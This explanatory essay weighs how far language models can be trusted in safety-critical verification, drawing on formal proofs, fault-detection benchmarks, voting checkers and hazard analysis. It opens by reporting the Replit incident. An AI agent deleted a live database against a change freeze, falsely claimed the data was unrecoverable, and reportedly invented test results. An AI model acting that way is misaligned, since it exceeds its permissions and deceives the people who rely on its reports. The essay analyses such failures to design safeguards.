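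The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, and the agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore them, Dhaka Stream reported. This was false, and Replit recovered the records. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback covering database changes. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page also records that the agent reportedly produced fake data and invented test results.

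Chemical engineers routinely go through a plant's design asking how each part could depart from its intended behaviour and whether the consequences would spread. The same exercise for an agent with access to a live database might look like this:

| What could go wrong | Would an ordinary analysis list it? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes live data | Yes, because people do it too | Let the agent work only on a copy |
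| The agent makes changes during a freeze | Yes, because staff also miss instructions | Remove its permission to make changes |
| Nobody can restore the data | Yes | Keep backups and practise restoring them |
| The agent wrongly says that nobody can restore the data | Perhaps not | Write recovery steps that don't rely on the agent |
| The agent invents test results | Perhaps not | Run the tests separately |

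Engineers can fill in the first three rows without a theory of language models. They couldn't have predicted that the agent would delete the database on the ninth day, but they didn't need to, because a locked database is safe whatever the agent tries to do. Masad wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", which is the right standard after the incident. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, but that instruction couldn't prevent it from making changes. The agent's later statement that it had "panicked" doesn't help much, since the same model generated it and it may not describe what caused the deletion.

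Rabanser and colleagues argue that their tests could have given warning. For example, rewording the instructions would have shown whether Replit's agent still followed the ban on deleting the database. That is plausible, but they didn't test the agent, and it is much easier to match a test to a failure that has already happened.

The fourth row is the hardest for traditional analysis because ordinary software that deletes a file doesn't usually then give its owner a persuasive but false account of the damage. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, and if he had started rebuilding the database by hand, he would have done work that one click could have saved. An agent's reports therefore belong on the list of things that can fail, and staff should check them against another source, as reactor operators check a strange gauge reading against another instrument.

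## Which safety-critical verification can be handed to a language model

Suppose a model finds one valid proof in every 100 attempts but can't identify it. If a program rejects every invalid proof, the model is slow but safe to use, because the 99 failures only use computing time. If the program accepts one invalid proof in 100, about half of the proofs it accepts will be wrong, because in every 100 attempts it will accept the one valid proof and, on average, 0.99 invalid ones.

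How much a model's own reliability matters therefore varies widely between verification jobs, depending on what would catch its mistakes.

### Work that a program can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs, and it comes with a program that checks the proofs. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013 as a way to prove that code was correct, as Fortnow recalls in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). The writer states a theorem in Lean and gives a proof in which every step applies a fixed rule to axioms or to results already proved. Regardless of who wrote the proof or how confident they were, the checker rejects it if any step doesn't follow, even one that a mathematician would skip as obvious.

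Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the largest test of this so far. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles first presented a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and he spent about a year repairing it. In 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line version in Lean in 11 days. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof come from those attempts.

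How the proof was built doesn't matter, although an engineer would worry about a bridge built the same way. The checker went through every step, and the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Lean's main public library.

OpenAI used Lean the same month to check a new proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down and give infinite speeds. According to Scientific American, the proof's Lean certificate "all but guarantees its correctness". The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for it. Lean greatly reduces how much people have to read, but they still have to read some of it. For an earlier set of OpenAI results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counted twelve formal statements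 for a person to read instead of 249 pages of mathematics.

Proofs can also cover the software that critical systems run on. Experts have used proof assistants to verify compilers, operating systems and cryptographic libraries, but Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that even they found the work slow and error-prone. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

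The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where test programs feed data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply when the input is smaller than 64 MB and the program runs on a modelled RISC-V processor under Linux. Under those conditions, the program will exit normally, without a crash or memory error. Testing can't establish this because there are 2^8,192 possible one-kilobyte inputs, and 30,000 successful trials would cover almost none of them.

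A proof about compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler, which translates the programmer's code into machine instructions and can have bugs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a complete program on x86 processors, which are far more common than RISC-V ones.

Lean's checker could have a bug too. A commenter on Fortnow's post had heard that such bugs are rare and seem to matter only in examples built to exploit them. Another replied that a swarm of AI agents might well find one. Anthropic also ran its proof of Fermat's theorem through a second, independently written checker. That makes it much less likely that a bug let an invalid proof through, because both programs would have to accept the same invalid step.

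Exact checks can be simpler than Lean. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studied agents that edit files and type commands. A check that each command had valid syntax and named an existing program caught half of the invalid commands and never blocked a valid one. Adding a comparison with each program's help text raised this to 95.8%, but also flagged 10% of the valid commands because the help text was incomplete or hard to extract.

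How an agent specifies an edit matters even more. If it asks to replace lines 40 to 52 and somebody has since added a line at the top of the file, the edit goes in the wrong place without an error message. Edits misplaced this way corrupted 99.1% of the files in Althoubi's test. If the agent instead quotes the text it wants to replace, and the software insists on a single exact match, an outdated edit fails and the agent can try again. A hospital could similarly require every drug order to name the patient instead of the bed.

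### A correct proof of the wrong property

A hospital pump delivers a painkiller into a patient's vein, and anything above 10 mg an hour is dangerous. A model proves that the pump stays within the limit whatever a nurse types in:

for every input x, rate(x) ≤ 10.

Lean accepts the proof, and the proof is correct. Then a patient returns from surgery with a pump attached to each arm, both delivering 8 mg an hour. Each pump is within its limit, but the patient is getting 16 mg. The hospital needed a different property,

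rate₁ + rate₂ ≤ 10,

and nobody had written it down. Verification succeeded and validation failed, as with the Boeing 737's MCAS software. A better prover wouldn't have helped, and neither would better self-assessment, because the model was right to be confident in its proof.

Mathematicians faced a milder version of this problem in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both published machine-checked refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that avoids this growth. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof established a slightly slower running time than the one in OpenAI's paper. Anthropic warned in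 its documentation that no machine checks whether its own Lean file and paper state the same thing.

The difference did no harm, since the slower time still refutes the hypothesis. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider read OpenAI's formal statement and found it correct for that weaker result. He also calculated that the algorithm behind the paper's main result does nothing cleverer than try every possibility until a puzzle has 2^131,071 variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result matters to theorists, but the algorithm would not help an engineer speed up a scheduling program.

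Andrew Dickson generalizes from this gap in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols, which patients and spacecraft are not. Engineers on NASA's Perseverance mission used a tool called PropCheck to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the lander would reach the surface safely, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the software. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

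He mainly criticized a more ambitious plan, in which researchers would prove that AI systems, or machines that make DNA, can't cause harm. He argued that such a proof would require simulating the human body. In 2022 a leading research group managed to simulate 20 minutes of a single very simple cell's life, and a person has about 36 trillion cells.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends a version of the plan that combines a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the AI's output against both. It concedes that any guarantee holds only relative to the model, but argues that the model can be inexact as long as it errs on the safe side. The pump's designers, for instance, don't need to know whether a patient has a second pump. They can assume there is always one running at full speed. If each pump delivers at most 5 mg an hour, the total can't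 exceed 10 mg an hour.

The same reasoning makes the DNA problem smaller. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, biologists could check whether any of its proteins can get it through the surface of a human cell, without simulating the rest of the body. Requiring viruses to pass this check would also block some useful gene therapies. The pump has a similar drawback, because a patient with only one pump who needs 8 mg would get 5 mg. Nurses might respond by attaching another pump, and a third would break the guarantee. Somebody might also give an injection by hand.

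Advocates of the approach would add a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious mode when they differ. A sensor that stopped every pump when the patient's breathing slowed would catch the third pump, the injection and probably some causes that nobody had considered. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of guard, which gives protection that the proof alone can't.

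Dickson is right that a proof about a pump doesn't guarantee anything about a patient, but his critics are right that a useful guarantee doesn't require a complete model of the patient. They also disagree less than their titles suggest. The reply limits its approach to fields with solid science, such as power grid control, and excludes chatbots. In a sceptical talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other AI safety work. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical. Those limits are a serious problem when specifying a rule like "do no harm", but they hardly matter when specifying a maximum dose.

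Someone still has to write the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that as proofs get easier to produce, choosing the right specification and assumptions becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but the pump example supports their point. They describe how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had a model translate a software kit into Lean and got 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. The exercise was useful, but it didn't establish that the remaining code was correct.

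If a model writes both the specification and the proof, Lean can confirm only that the two match. Someone who understands the ward and knows enough Lean has to read the specification. Models can help by looking for situations, such as a patient with two pumps, that satisfy the specification but would still hurt somebody.

### When the model gives the verdict

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an older experiment that shows how much the checker matters. GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging blocks, and 40 of its first 100 plans were valid. When an exact program checked the plans and sent back the errors, GPT-4's revisions raised the number of valid plans to 88. When GPT-4 checked the plans itself, only 55 were valid at the end, and it approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Newer models are much better judges, but they can still make mistakes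 that an exact checker wouldn't.

*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) tested newer models on a more serious task. Its system, NLForge, looks for memory faults, in which a program uses memory it shouldn't, such as memory it has already released. In a medical device, such a fault could stop the software or cause a wrong dose.

A program consists of functions that call one another. NLForge starts with the functions that call no others and has a model summarize each one in a fixed format but largely in ordinary English. The summary covers what the function does with memory and what must be true before it is called, such as "p must not have been previously freed". The model then moves up to the functions that call these and checks that each caller meets the conditions, using the summaries in place of the called functions' full code. It continues until it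 has covered the whole program. No exact checker verifies the summaries or the final verdict.

Li and Song ran NLForge with four models on 2,786 tasks from a 2026 software-verification competition and compared the results with those of three conventional tools. Of these tasks, 1,266 contained a fault.

| | Faults found | Faults missed | False alarms | No answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
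| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,262 | 4 | 354 | 0 | −2,198 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,101 | 165 | 230 | 0 | −5,279 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,181 | 85 | 330 | 0 | −4,439 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1,160 | 106 | 424 | 0 | −6,824 |
| CPAchecker | 1,174 | 0 | 0 | 247 | 3,904 |
| Symbiotic | 1,220 | 2 | 0 | 301 | 3,682 |
| UAutomizer | 620 | 0 | 0 | 895 | 3,162 |

The last column shows each tool's score, calculated from these counts with the competition's formula. A tool earns one point for finding a fault and two for correctly passing a sound program. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a missed fault, and scores zero when it gives no answer. All four models scored below zero, so a tool that never answered would have beaten them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found more faults than any conventional tool, but the conventional tools scored better overall because they gave no answer when they couldn't settle a case.

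Under these penalties, it is best not to answer when the probability f that a program contains a fault is between about 6% and 94%. Passing the program earns 2(1 − f) − 32f points on average, which is positive only when f is below 1/17. Reporting a fault earns f − 16(1 − f) points on average, which is positive only when f is above 16/17.

A missed fault should carry a larger penalty than a false alarm because it gives the developer a reason to stop looking, and the faulty program then goes into the pump. After a false alarm, the developer only spends an hour looking at sound code. For critical software, the penalty for a missed fault should probably be much more than twice the penalty for a false alarm.

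Large numbers of false alarms can still do a lot of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised them on 23% of the sound programs. In a collection where only 1% of programs had a fault, it would produce about 23 false alarms for every correct one, and developers who had checked twenty false alarms in a row would probably start to skim. They might then miss the real fault even though the model had reported it.

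If the conventional tool ran first and the model took the tasks it left unanswered, the model would get the kind of task it handles worst. Of the 247 tasks that CPAchecker left unanswered, 246 involved data structures such as linked lists. On tasks of that type, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 44% of the sound programs and missed four faults, while it missed none on other tasks.

When three of the models worked from summaries instead of reading the whole program at once, the total number of faults they missed fell from 301 to 216, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms on data structures rose from 110 to 206. Li and Song recommend using such verifiers to support people's decisions, not to guarantee that software is safe. A developer can check the code for a fault the model reports and act on it, but shouldn't release critical software just because the model found nothing.

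### Adding more checkers

If one model misses too many faults, a hospital could use several and hold back any program that at least one of them flags. If each model misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, three models will all miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of the time.

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses have a cause that affects all of them, such as a misconception that every model picked up from the same textbooks. These faults make up 1% of the total, and nobody catches them. Each checker misses 9.1% of the rest independently, so the three together miss

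1% + 99% × 0.091³ ≈ 1.1%.

| Number of checkers | Faults missed if all misses are independent | Faults missed if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

When checkers share a cause of failure, a fourth or fifth is almost useless, and each one adds false alarms. Three independent checkers with Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate would between them flag 55% of sound programs.

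Watts and Sokol tested voting in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. A model wrote an answer, and six checkers of the same generation voted on whether to accept it. If too few approved, the model wrote another. On a mathematics problem where a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, voting cut errors from 62% to 15.6%. On a prompt designed to make a customer-service bot reveal a password, it cut leaks from 22% to 3.2%. Both tests used models that are now several generations old.

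The paper also estimates the cost of reducing failures to one in a trillion. If all bad answers are equally likely to fool a checker, the mathematics task would cost 50 times as much as it would without checkers. If some are more convincing than others, it would cost 109 times as much. For the password task, the corresponding estimates are 41 and 160 times.

These estimates depend on at least one safe answer being more convincing to the checkers than every unsafe one. If a wrong answer is more convincing than any right one, extra votes make it more likely to be selected. The estimates also come from at most 100 sample answers per task. A very convincing wrong answer that turns up 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, so these samples give little support for the figure of one in a trillion.

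Using models from different companies should help, but perhaps not much. Kaddour and colleagues tested models from three companies, and the models mostly made the same wrong predictions about software repairs. The overlap may be different when models look for faults.

A hospital could measure the overlap by planting 1,000 known faults in its software and counting how many all three checkers miss. All three would miss about one fault if their errors were independent, and about 11 if they had the shared cause in the table. The test works only if the planted faults resemble real ones, and the hospital would have to repeat it whenever a developer replaced a model.

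Checks that work in different ways are probably better than checks that share the same weaknesses. Novaknown reports that other instances of the same models reviewed Anthropic's Lean proof about 3-SAT, and that models also compared it with the printed version. Lean didn't share the models' blind spots, so an invalid step was unlikely to pass its check. A misreading of the theorem could still have gone unnoticed, because the same models produced the Lean proof and compared it with the printed version. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements by hand, but he didn't compare them with the papers.

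### Hazards that nobody has listed

Before a hospital buys an infusion pump, somebody should ask how it might hurt a patient. A good analyst walks around the ward, sees a patient with a line in each arm, and asks what happens if both lines carry the same drug. There is no complete list of hazards to check the analyst's work against, so a missed hazard goes unnoticed until somebody gets hurt. Raising a false one only takes up a short discussion.

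Models can already do something similar with software. A program has a logic bug when it breaks a rule about how it should behave, and that rule may not be written down anywhere. These bugs seldom cause the crashes and other failures that automatic tools look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. To find such a bug, a model has to work out the rule, which is part of what a hazard analyst does.

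Software is an easier case, though, because a model can infer many of the rules from the code, and a developer can usually confirm a suspected bug by running the program. But the code for a pump may not indicate that patients sometimes have two pumps.

How a hospital uses the model's list matters as much as the list's quality. Suppose human analysts find 80% of the hazards and a model independently finds 60%. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, compared with 20% for the analysts alone. But if the model's long list leads the analysts to put in less effort and they find only 50%, the two together miss 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, the same as the analysts working alone at full effort. The hospital could help prevent this by asking the analysts to finish their own list before they see the model's.

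Two lists also allow a rough estimate of how many hazards are on neither list. If the analysts list 40 hazards, the model lists 30, and 24 appear on both, the model found 24 of the analysts' 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists contain 46 different hazards, so about four are missing.

This estimate fails when the analysts and the model miss the same hazards. If there are ten more hazards that neither would think of, the lists stay the same and the estimate is still four. The model learned largely from what people have written, including accident reports and safety manuals, so it is likely to miss some of the same hazards as the analysts. A large overlap between the lists could therefore reflect this shared knowledge, and doesn't show that few hazards remain.

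A fair comparison between models and human analysts would use designs whose hazards were discovered later, and would keep reports of those hazards out of the model's training data, as SciPredict did with its experiments. The researchers should count the hazards each side missed and check whether they were the same ones. They should also count each side's useless suggestions, because a model that lists 5,000 hazards may well include the right one without helping anyone find it.

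Until such results exist, the case for keeping people in charge is stronger for this kind of verification than for any other. But people sometimes do this work badly, as the MCAS crashes show, so it is worth asking a model as well.

### What regulators ask for

*The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) gave Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, non-binding advice before today's models existed. It concluded that the regulator's safety principles were strong, but that the guidance for applying them needed interpretation before it would make sense for machine learning. It identified possible uses in warning operators that safety systems were under stress and in automating simple tasks. It also described the malfunctions of such systems as "mysterious" and the methods for validating them as unfinished.

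The advice discusses a two-legged approach that the regulator already used for computer-based systems. One leg is evidence that the developer built the system well, and the other is independent evidence that it works. An exact checker from another source could add a lot to the independent evidence, but a second copy of the model that wrote the software would add little.

In civil aviation, under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers must qualify any tool that replaces a verification step if nobody verifies the tool's output. If a language model wrote proofs and Lean's checker verified them, this rule would require qualifying the checker rather than the model. If the model instead approved code on its own judgement, the model itself would have to be qualified, and its developer would need to show how often it misses a fault.
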